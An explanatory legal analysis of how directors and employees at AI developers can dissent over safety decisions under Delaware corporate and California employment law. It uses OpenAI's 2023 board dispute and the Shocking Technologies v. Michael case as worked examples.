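# The legal position of directors and employees who dissent over safety decisions at AI developers

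## Who makes safety decisions at an AI developer, and what directors and staff owe it

An AI developer must decide, many times a year, whether a model is safe enough to keep training, to use inside the company or to sell. Some people inside the company will disagree with these decisions, and what they can do depends mostly on whether they are directors or employees. Only directors have a vote, and they owe the company fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Employees can usually be dismissed at short notice, but several statutes protect those who report certain dangers, and few of those statutes cover directors.

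Most large American developers are Delaware corporations, and American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a company's directors, officers and stockholders, wherever the company operates. Employment disputes are generally governed by the law of the place where the employee works, which for most of these companies' staff is California.

### From the board to the staff

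In Delaware, the board of directors is ultimately responsible for the company's business. According to Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), boards appoint and supervise officers (the chief executive and other senior executives), who run daily operations, but make major decisions themselves, such as whether to sell the company. The officers hire and direct everyone else. The chief executive or a deputy therefore normally decides whether to release a model, unless the board has reserved that decision or chooses to take it over. A board can also assign safety to a committee of directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

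Stockholders elect the directors and may sell their shares, but they do not manage the company. Practical Law cites *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), in which the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held that stockholders cannot adopt a by-law letting them appoint and remove officers, even if they have the votes to pass it.

Under section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a board acts by majority vote of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum, unless the charter or by-laws require more votes. On a board of seven with the usual quorum of four, three votes can be enough. The statute gives power to the board as a body, so a single director, even one who is plainly right, cannot halt a release, give orders to staff or commit the company to anything. A 4–3 decision binds the company as fully as a unanimous one. A dissenting director can at least force the others to meet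 and discuss a decision, because the board may act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing.

A company's charter can change how board votes are counted. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that before Anthropic's stock market listing, its chief executive could break a tied board vote. One of the seven seats was empty at the time, so the six directors could split evenly.

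### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

The duty of care requires directors to learn the material facts reasonably available to them before they decide. Delaware courts find a breach only if the directors were grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and to keep their own interests out of the decision. Officers also owe both duties.

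Courts rarely second-guess decisions that meet these standards. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors who were informed, had no personal stake and acted in good faith also acted in the company's interest, and they let the decision stand without asking whether it was wise. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that most of the directors had a conflict of interest. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company, a far harder test.

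If a board reads the test results on a new model, hears from the safety staff who oppose its release, and approves the release by four votes to three, the three dissents do not make the decision unlawful. They may even help the majority, since they show that the board heard the case against release. A dissenter has a better argument if management kept bad results from the board, because the board can then hardly claim to have informed itself. The executives who withheld the results may also have breached their own duties.

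Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law also allows exculpation, meaning that a company's charter can free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Nearly every large Delaware company has such a term. It cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal gain. Since 2022 a charter may also protect senior officers, but only against claims that stockholders bring in their own right. The company can still sue a careless officer, and a stockholder can still sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. Because exculpation covers only damages, a court may still issue an injunction ordering a careless board to do something or stop doing it.

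A charter has limited power to protect directors' decisions from court review. In *Totta v. CCSB Financial* (2022), according to Practical Law, the company's charter declared the board's good-faith decisions on certain matters conclusive and binding, but the Court of Chancery still reviewed the directors' conduct under its usual standards.

### The duty of oversight

Often the complaint is that directors made no decision at all, because they never looked for problems. In *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company whose staff had allegedly paid doctors for referrals, the Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to have some system that brings legal and safety problems to their attention. The Delaware Supreme Court settled the test ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system of reporting or controls,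 or if they had one and consciously ignored its reports. In either case, they must have known that they were not doing their job. Knowingly failing to do it is bad faith, which counts as disloyalty, so exculpation does not protect them. But bad faith is hard to prove, and the *Caremark* court called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

For two decades stockholders almost never got past a motion to dismiss, until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In 2015 listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. Managers had received warnings for years, but the board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report such warnings to it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed, reasoning that for a company with one product line, the safety of that product was "mission critical" and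 the directors had to make some effort to oversee it. The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and, on the facts alleged, treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

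A plaintiff could cite these rulings against an AI developer, whose product line is about as narrow as Blue Bell's, but would face two difficulties. First, a board with a working safety committee has a system, so a claim that it had none would fail at once. Second, Blue Bell and Boeing both operated under detailed federal safety rules, while a frontier developer operates under far fewer. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach thousands of customers. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the company broke any law, and the court was reluctant to treat a poorly managed business risk as bad faith, though it did not rule out the possibility.

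Dissent inside the company matters a good deal to a claim that directors ignored warnings. A safety researcher's memo, or a director's objection recorded in the minutes, is dated evidence of a warning, so directors who received it cannot later say they did not know.

In January 2023, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe the same duty of oversight as directors. Stockholders had sued David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources at McDonald's, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must watch for trouble within their own area of responsibility and report it upward. As with directors, they are liable only if they acted in bad faith. An officer who runs safety at an AI developer therefore has a legal duty to tell the chief executive or the board about serious warnings, but a researcher two levels down has only the duties set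 by the job description and company policy.

### Unlawful decisions, departures from the framework, and lawful dangers

People who object to a safety decision tend to call it reckless or wrong. They could mean any of three things, and their legal position depends heavily on which.

Directors may not make a decision they know breaks the law, however profitable it looks. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company with a long record of safety violations and a mine explosion that had killed 29 people, the Court of Chancery wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." A board that breaks the law because it calculates that the fine will cost less than compliance acts in bad faith, so it loses the protection of both the business judgment rule and exculpation. Statutes on AI are new and their terms are vague, so directors may not be sure whether a rule applies to their model.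 If they rely in good faith on a lawyer's advice that it does not, they have not knowingly broken it, even if a court later reads the rule differently.

A safety decision may also depart from the developer's frontier AI framework, its published account of how it manages catastrophic risk. On its own, the framework is a company policy. It ranks below statute, the charter and the by-laws, and the board can usually amend it or make an exception. The same promise in the charter would bind directors more tightly, because directors who fail to follow the charter may breach their fiduciary duties, as Practical Law notes. Departing from the framework can still be illegal if a statute requires compliance, as California's SB 53 does for large developers. The company may also break the law if it keeps telling customers or investors that it follows the framework when it does not, even if the underlying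 safety decision is lawful.

Finally, the decision may be lawful but dangerous. A board might release a model that its own evaluators believe will help criminals write malicious software, at a time when no statute forbids it. Directors have wide discretion over such decisions. In the nearest precedent, stockholders sued Citigroup's directors for failing to foresee losses from subprime mortgages. The Court of Chancery dismissed most of the case in 2009, including the entire oversight claim, because it is the directors' job to judge how much risk a business should take. The same discretion allows a board to delay a lucrative release out of caution without fearing that a judge will second-guess the lost revenue.

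Many of the most serious disagreements about advanced AI are of this last kind, where a dissenter has the least law to rely on. One of the few relevant legal questions is whose interests the directors are supposed to serve.

### Ordinary corporations and public benefit corporations

The directors of an ordinary corporation serve that company and its stockholders. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, sued to broaden that duty. He argued that Meta's public stockholders are mostly institutions that hold shares across the whole economy, so directors loyal to them should not pursue gains for Meta that cause larger losses to the economy. Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the case in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in the particular firm, and that a trial court was not free to adopt another model even if the idea were sound. He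 illustrated McRitchie's concern with pollution, which can be profitable if no legal mechanism makes the firm bear the cost, and answered that other laws, such as prohibitions and taxes, can address the problem.

A Meta director who wants to hold back a model because it might harm people outside the company must therefore show that the harm would also hurt Meta, through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. This is rarely difficult, and under the business judgment rule no court will examine the connection closely. But if the harm would fall only on outsiders, the director cannot tell colleagues that their duty to the company requires them to prevent it.

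Laster added that a company could get the result McRitchie wanted by tailoring its directors' duties in its charter. Practical Law describes less room for this, because a corporation may change its directors' duties only as far as a statute allows, and the general corporation statute allows rather little. But Delaware offers a ready-made alternative, the public benefit corporation (PBC), which both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company have adopted.

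Section 365 of the corporation law requires a PBC's directors to balance three things: the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's prospectus repeats this requirement, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* shows, and the company's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. A director there can oppose a release solely because it would endanger the public. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warned investors that pursuing the public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, reducing near-term stockholder value.

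But the duty to balance is weak. Section 365 assigns no weights, so a majority that wants to release a model can cite the benefits to humanity as freely as the minority can cite the risks. The section treats directors as having met their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict who strikes the balance badly has not acted in bad faith, so exculpation applies. Directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of the public benefit, and only stockholders above a set threshold can sue over the balance.

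*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's pre-listing explanation of its governance, says that PBC status permits directors to balance stakeholders' interests but "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders". To remedy this shortcoming, Anthropic changed who picks the directors.

### Who elects and removes the directors

Directors who vote against management on safety keep their seats only as long as the people who elect them want them to. Each large developer has a different arrangement for electing directors.

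OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, runs OpenAI's business. The restructuring of October 2025 gave the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, the power to appoint and replace OpenAI Group's directors. The foundation's safety committee also has a say over releases. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, is an ordinary corporation whose stockholders elect the board, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together held a little over half of the votes because they own most of a class of shares with ten votes each.

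Meta has a similar arrangement with a single founder. In 2024 Laster said that Mark Zuckerberg held 13.6% of the equity and a "hard majority" of the votes. Meta has since proposed a recapitalization to preserve that control, and a challenge to the proposal reached the Court of Chancery in late October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

SpaceX, the parent company of the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offering concentrated power with Elon Musk, its chief executive, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so the Delaware rulings described above do not bind its board, but Texas has its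 own statutory business judgment rule for listed companies.

Anthropic's structure is the most elaborate. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after it had sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Two shares that the public cannot buy settle who sits on the board:

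| Share | Holder | Power over the board |
|---|---|---|
| Class T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | Casts 50.1% of the vote for the other three directors and on most other stockholder matters |
| Class A | Public investors, staff and the founders themselves | Share the remaining 49.9% |

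Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four seats were filled in October 2026: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; the national security expert Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, and NDTV Profit adds that they have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees thought a planned release was too dangerous, they could advise against it, and then replace directors until a majority of the board was willing to stop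 it.

The founders' share was not in Anthropic's first draft of the prospectus, according to The Legal 500, which compared the seven drafts. The founders decide by majority how to vote the share, and if they cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The share lapses only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days and a further 450-day transition has passed, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, The Standard reports, which makes it harder to change the directors suddenly.

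The trust's final authority is less certain than the table suggests. loops read the charter as it stood before the listing and found nothing that let other stockholders override the trust, but presumed that the trust's own agreement, which is not public, contained some such mechanism. The commentator thezvi read the later prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which carry votes on a narrow set of issues. If thezvi is right, a trust-appointed director who blocks a release that founders and staff both want is less secure than four seats out of seven would imply.

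### The employee's position

In California, as in nearly every American state, employment without a fixed term is at will, meaning either side may end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. An employer therefore does not need good cause to dismiss a researcher who keeps raising safety concerns. To challenge the dismissal, the researcher must identify a legal rule that makes the reason for it unlawful, such as a statute protecting certain reports or the California courts' rule against dismissals that violate fundamental public policy. The standard example of a dismissal that violates public policy is firing someone for refusing to commit a crime.

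Employees owe the company loyalty while they work there. They may not work for a competitor on the side, use the company's property for their own ends or divert its business. Employees who are not officers do not generally owe the full fiduciary duties of a director. They can disagree with management, even bluntly, without breaching their duty of loyalty, but section 2856 of California's Labor Code requires them to comply substantially with their employer's directions unless doing so is impossible or unlawful or would impose new and unreasonable burdens. An engineer may therefore refuse to help with an unlawful release. If the release is dangerous but lawful, the exception for unlawful directions does not apply, and refusing is usually a ground for dismissal.

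Employees of AI developers also sign confidentiality agreements, which typically cover model designs, test results, internal messages and unreleased plans. This material includes most of the evidence that a safety complaint would need. The agreements still bind employees after they leave. An employee who breaches one risks dismissal and a claim for damages, and trade secret law may apply even without a contract.

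Federal law makes some exceptions. No company may use a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, about a possible violation of securities law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes a person immune from trade secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Neither rule covers disclosures to journalists or helps an employee who complains that the company is about to do something lawful but very dangerous.

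## OpenAI's board in November 2023: directors who acted against the chief executive

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that it had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. Much of the evidence about these events comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder, brought against Altman and OpenAI. The judge dismissed Musk's claims after a three-week trial in 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. By then, most of the people involved had testified under oath.

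The directors acted against Altman because they had decided that they could not rely on what he told them, including what he told them about safety. They were not voting on whether a particular model was safe, but a board that cannot rely on what its chief executive says can hardly supervise safety decisions.

### A charity with no stockholders

In 2023 OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware charity, controlled the whole group, including the for-profit business that sold ChatGPT. Microsoft and other investors had put billions of dollars into that business under terms that put its duty to the charity's mission before any obligation to make a profit. Neither they nor anyone else outside the charity's board could vote on who sat on it, because the charity had no stock. The certificate of incorporation irrevocably dedicates the charity's property to charitable purposes and states that the charity does not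 exist for anyone's private gain. The certificate is included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general.

Delaware courts judge a charity's directors by the standards they developed for businesses, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) points out, citing *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). OpenAI's directors therefore owed the usual duties of care and loyalty and could expect similar deference from a court, but they owed their loyalty to the charitable purpose. If they honestly believed, on reasonable information, that a decision served that purpose, they could make it even if investors lost a large amount of money.

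The state attorney general, acting for the public, is in practice the main person who can hold a charity's directors to its purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in that role. Day to day, however, OpenAI's board was "answerable only to itself", as The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* put it.

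### The dispute over Helen Toner's seat

The board had eight members in 2019 and six by the autumn of 2023. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo (chief executive of Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology).

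In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a research paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with the more cautious approach of its rival Anthropic. Altman objected to the paper. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever thought that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He and Altman discussed asking Toner to leave the board, and Sutskever at one point supported the idea. Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out.

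The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that the paper was a pretext for removing Toner, and that without her Altman would have had a majority to appoint new directors who agreed with him. Removing Toner against her will took four votes of six, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three. If she had resigned under pressure, those three would have been a majority of the remaining five, provided they voted together. Gwern was inferring Altman's motives, but the independent directors could make the same calculation, and they had reason to think their own majority might not last.

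Sutskever, who thought the board should dismiss Altman, was meanwhile discussing him with the three independent directors. He testified that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots, and he produced a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo to the three directors using a form of disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

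### Removing a director and removing a chief executive

Sutskever and the independent directors together had four votes. Altman was both a director and the chief executive, and the bylaws treated the two positions differently.

Under those bylaws, adopted in January 2016, the directors were also the corporation's only "members". In a charity without stock, members do much of what stockholders do elsewhere, including electing and removing directors. OpenAI's members could remove a director with or without cause. A majority of them could do so by signing a document, without holding a meeting or telling the others, but the directors could not use this procedure when acting as the board.

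| Step | Votes needed on a board of six | Warning to the other directors |
|---|---|---|
| Members remove a director by written consent | Four | None |
| Board removes the chief executive at a special meeting | A majority of those present, with at least four present | 48 hours if given by phone, in person or electronically |
| Board removes the chief executive by written consent | All six | None, but every director must sign |

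Altman could have blocked a written consent of the board by not signing. But if the four first used their power as members to remove him and Brockman as directors, they became the entire board, and their four signatures made the consent unanimous. The trial evidence is consistent with this route. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November the four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. If they had instead decided at a special meeting, leaving Brockman out would have broken the notice rule.

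The original certificate of incorporation says that the corporation has no members, although Delaware law requires a nonstock corporation to have them. A certificate normally overrides bylaws, so a lawyer for Altman could have tried to base an argument on this.

A better argument might have been that the directors used a permitted procedure unfairly. In *Ghatty v. Mudili* (2025), three directors of a small consulting company gave proper notice of a special meeting, then used it to remove the other two directors as officers. The agenda did not mention the removals and proposed a larger role for one of the two. Vice Chancellor Will left both men in office. She held that directors are entitled to fair notice of what a special meeting will decide, even when they lack the votes to stop it, because notice lets them consult a lawyer or try to change a colleague's mind. She relied on rulings from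 2002 and 2016, so the principle already existed when OpenAI's directors acted.

Altman and Brockman were also outvoted, and they needed to win back only one colleague, which Sutskever feared they would do. Still, *Ghatty* concerned a meeting, and it is harder to call secrecy unfair when the bylaws expressly let members act without notice. Even a successful challenge would have made the decision only voidable, so it could be undone, but the company could also cure the defect later. Altman returned as chief executive without suing.

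### What a chief executive must tell the board

OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and said that this hindered the directors in doing their job. It gave no examples.

Delaware law requires officers to give the board the information it needs to carry out its duties, and not to mislead it. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against a chief executive who had allegedly negotiated a merger without telling his board about a proposal for much higher pay at the combined company. The test was whether a reasonable director would have considered the information important. A chief executive therefore doesn't have to report a good deal of ordinary business, but must disclose a personal interest in a decision before the board. Giving a false answer to a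 director's question is more serious than failing to volunteer the information.

The allegations that emerged later varied in seriousness. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, reported Toner's testimony that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Whether Altman had to tell the board in advance depends on how significant the launch looked at the time, and OpenAI had presented it as a research preview. Field lists more serious complaints, that Altman misled directors about OpenAI's safety processes and about his ownership of its startup fund. Directors cannot oversee safety if they are misinformed about which reviews a model has passed.

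But the directors did not have to prove any of this. Under the bylaws, OpenAI's officers served "at the pleasure of the Board", so the board could remove Altman because it had lost confidence in him.

### From the dismissal to the return

On Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman that he was fired and announced it publicly. Brockman, the board's chair, had not known that they were meeting to fire Altman, Fortune (2023) reported. The directors removed Brockman from the board but hoped to keep him as an employee. He resigned within hours.

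Over the weekend the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that it would be consistent with the mission. Her answer is legally defensible, because a charity exists for its purpose, and directors who honestly conclude that a subsidiary is working against that purpose may let the subsidiary fail. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but not in those of that weekend.

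Toner also said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her by claiming that the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if they stayed and the company fell apart (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). That claim was weak because the directors governed a charity. They had to consider the damage, since wrecking the charity's main asset for no good reason could be a breach, but the law did not require them to preserve the company in all circumstances.

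The directors held talks about merging with Anthropic, which was initially excited by the idea, according to Sutskever's deposition, as reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. On Sunday 19 November they replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

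Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had meanwhile offered to hire Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. On Monday employees circulated a letter in which they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 750 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati, whose name came first, and Sutskever, who had written the memo and voted for the dismissal.

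On 21 November, the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. The company confirmed the new board on 29 November in Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, was chair, and the other members were the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to stay. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Altman did not regain his board seat, and Taylor promised an independent review.

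No investor, employee or executive had the legal power to remove Toner and McCauley. Only a majority of the members could do that, and the members were the directors. Toner and McCauley resigned as part of a settlement. They could legally have refused, but they would have been left in undisputed control of a company with almost no employees.

### What the WilmerHale review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report. WilmerHale concluded that the former directors had acted within their broad discretion, and that their public statement had accurately described their reasons. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." These conclusions are consistent because a board with discretion may dismiss a chief executive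 even when his conduct does not require it.

WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors removed Altman. It found that they acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. It also found that they expected the removal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. Taylor told reporters that the review found the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat.

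WilmerHale also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". This seems to contradict the complaint about safety processes, but both can be true if the directors objected to being misled rather than to any one product being unsafe. Toner's testimony supports this reading, since she attributed the dismissal to Altman's pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty and candour, rather than to any single act. Murati also testified that her concerns were "completely management related". According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she complained that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite.

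The summary is limited as evidence because the board that commissioned the review was formed under the settlement that brought Altman back, and outsiders cannot check the findings against the full report. But the findings that the former directors acted lawfully and described their reasons accurately are easier to believe because they were not the ones most convenient to Altman.

### A lawful decision that outside pressure undid

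On one reading, the structure worked as designed until people with money at stake overrode it. The founders had given the charity control so that directors without a financial interest could overrule the business. Three such directors and a co-founder did so, by a method the bylaws allowed and for reasons WilmerHale did not fault.

The directors came under pressure from people with a great deal to lose. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, supplied its computing power and offered overnight to hire its staff. Many employees held equity, and the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Sutskever put his own stake at about $7 billion when he testified in 2026, but denied that he had worried about losing his equity in 2023, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist in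 May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

The staff also made up their minds without some important evidence. Toner testified that Murati's concerns had been a significant factor in the board's decision, but that Murati showed no interest in telling her own team this. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Employees who saw their interim chief executive's name at the top of the letter could not have known that she had supplied much of the case against Altman.

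### A lawful decision badly prepared and explained

On the other reading, the directors had the power to act but used it badly. Sutskever, who voted with them, testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced in board matters. He had been considering his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, so there had been time to investigate.

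Sutskever's memo included secondhand claims that he had not verified. In it, he alleged that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a company lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought about sending the model GPT-4 Turbo to the deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. He told Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this."

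None of this shows that the allegations were false, and the directors could also draw on their own experience of Altman. But when employees, Microsoft and finally Shear asked what he had done, the directors had only one sentence about candour and no documented findings they were willing to show. They had also not made sure that Murati would defend the decision. According to Toner, Murati was unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, while Toner thought that doing so was partly Murati's job.

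The directors' need for secrecy explains some of this, because a full inquiry would have meant interviewing people close to Altman, who might have warned him in time to win back Sutskever's vote. But it does not explain why the directors still gave the staff almost no facts after 17 November, when they had nothing left to hide from him. They may have feared a defamation claim or exposing Murati, but they could have hired an outside law firm at once and asked the staff to wait for its findings. The evidence therefore better supports the second reading. It is much less certain that better preparation would have been enough, since Microsoft's offer would have been just as attractive.

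OpenAI has since made it harder to dismiss its chief executive. The bylaws it adopted in October 2025 require two thirds of the for-profit company's nonemployee directors to agree, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which cites an expert witness for Musk.

### A vote against a mass resignation

Four directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive immediately, without anyone's permission, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. The employees had no vote, and a threat to leave from any one of them would have changed little, but together they could take away most of what made the company valuable. California law helped them by making most noncompete agreements unenforceable, so Microsoft could have hired nearly the whole staff.

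Neither the four directors nor the staff relied on whistleblower law, which protects people who report wrongdoing from punishment by those with power over them. Nobody at OpenAI could sack the directors, and the bylaws let them remove Altman whether or not he had broken any law. The staff were not reporting a violation. As at-will employees they were free to leave, and OpenAI could hardly have punished 750 of them by dismissing them. Federal labour law protects some collective protests over working conditions. It is much less clear that it protects a protest over who should run the company, and it excludes managers such as Murati.

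Murati was more exposed before 17 November, when she was passing evidence about Altman, her boss, to a director. If he had found out and dismissed her, California's general whistleblower statute probably would not have protected her. It covers reports of suspected violations of law, and she herself described her complaints as purely about management.

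## Shocking Technologies v. Michael: what a director may do after losing a vote

A director who loses a vote on safety remains on the board, still has a right to see the company's records and still owes the company a duty of loyalty. In November 2023 four of OpenAI's directors had enough votes to act alone. Most dissenters do not, and may be tempted to seek an ally outside the board with more power over the company. Simon Michael, a fund manager on the board of a Californian start-up, did this in 2011, and the company sued him for disloyalty. His dispute was about pay and board seats rather than safety, but few Delaware rulings cover in such detail how far an outvoted director may go.

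### A start-up short of cash

Shocking Technologies, a Delaware corporation based in San Jose, was developing materials to protect electronic devices from static electricity. It had less than $300,000 in revenue in 2011 and depended on investors for cash. Michael joined the board in 2009, after his fund and people he brought in supplied about $4 million of a $10 million funding round.

In August 2011 Lex Kosowsky, the founder and chief executive, asked for 1.25 million stock options, twice his previous award. Michael wanted to tie the options to the company's performance. Two other directors, Gary Kennedy and James Hogan, sided with Kosowsky, and Michael concluded that Kosowsky controlled them. Michael also wanted a second board seat for the investors in the later funding rounds, including his own fund. They had provided about 60% of the company's capital but chose only one of its six directors.

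Michael first tried persuasion. He emailed the other directors, talked to Kosowsky for five hours and pressed for a special board meeting. When that meeting changed little, he and his fund called a stockholder meeting, where he complained that Kosowsky dominated the board. But he was also planning something harsher, which he called his "big Stick". In an email to a fellow investor, he predicted that Kosowsky would throw a fit at the idea of another director and then compromise "to keep the company funded".

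Shocking apparently had no plan for raising cash except from Littelfuse, a maker of surge-protection products that held warrants to buy another $3 million of shares on fixed terms until 5 December 2011. Shortly before Littelfuse made its decision, Michael rang its representative, Paul Dickinson, six times. He told Dickinson that Littelfuse had the leverage to demand better terms, perhaps including a board seat. He also revealed that no other investor was likely to come forward, at a time when people close to the company thought that two well-known investors were still considering investing. Littelfuse bought the shares anyway, and a few weeks later the company sued.

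### Where the court drew the line

In *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (2012), Vice Chancellor Noble held after a trial that Michael had breached his duty of loyalty by trying to deprive the company of money it needed to survive and by giving confidential information to a party that was bargaining against it. The judge found nothing disloyal in the rest of Michael's campaign.

| What Michael did | The court's view |
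|---|---|
| Opposed the chief executive's pay and sought another board seat | Permitted |
| Criticized management openly at the stockholders' meeting | Permitted |
| Urged Littelfuse to hold back cash the company needed to survive | Disloyal |
| Told Littelfuse that the company had no other likely investor | Disloyal |

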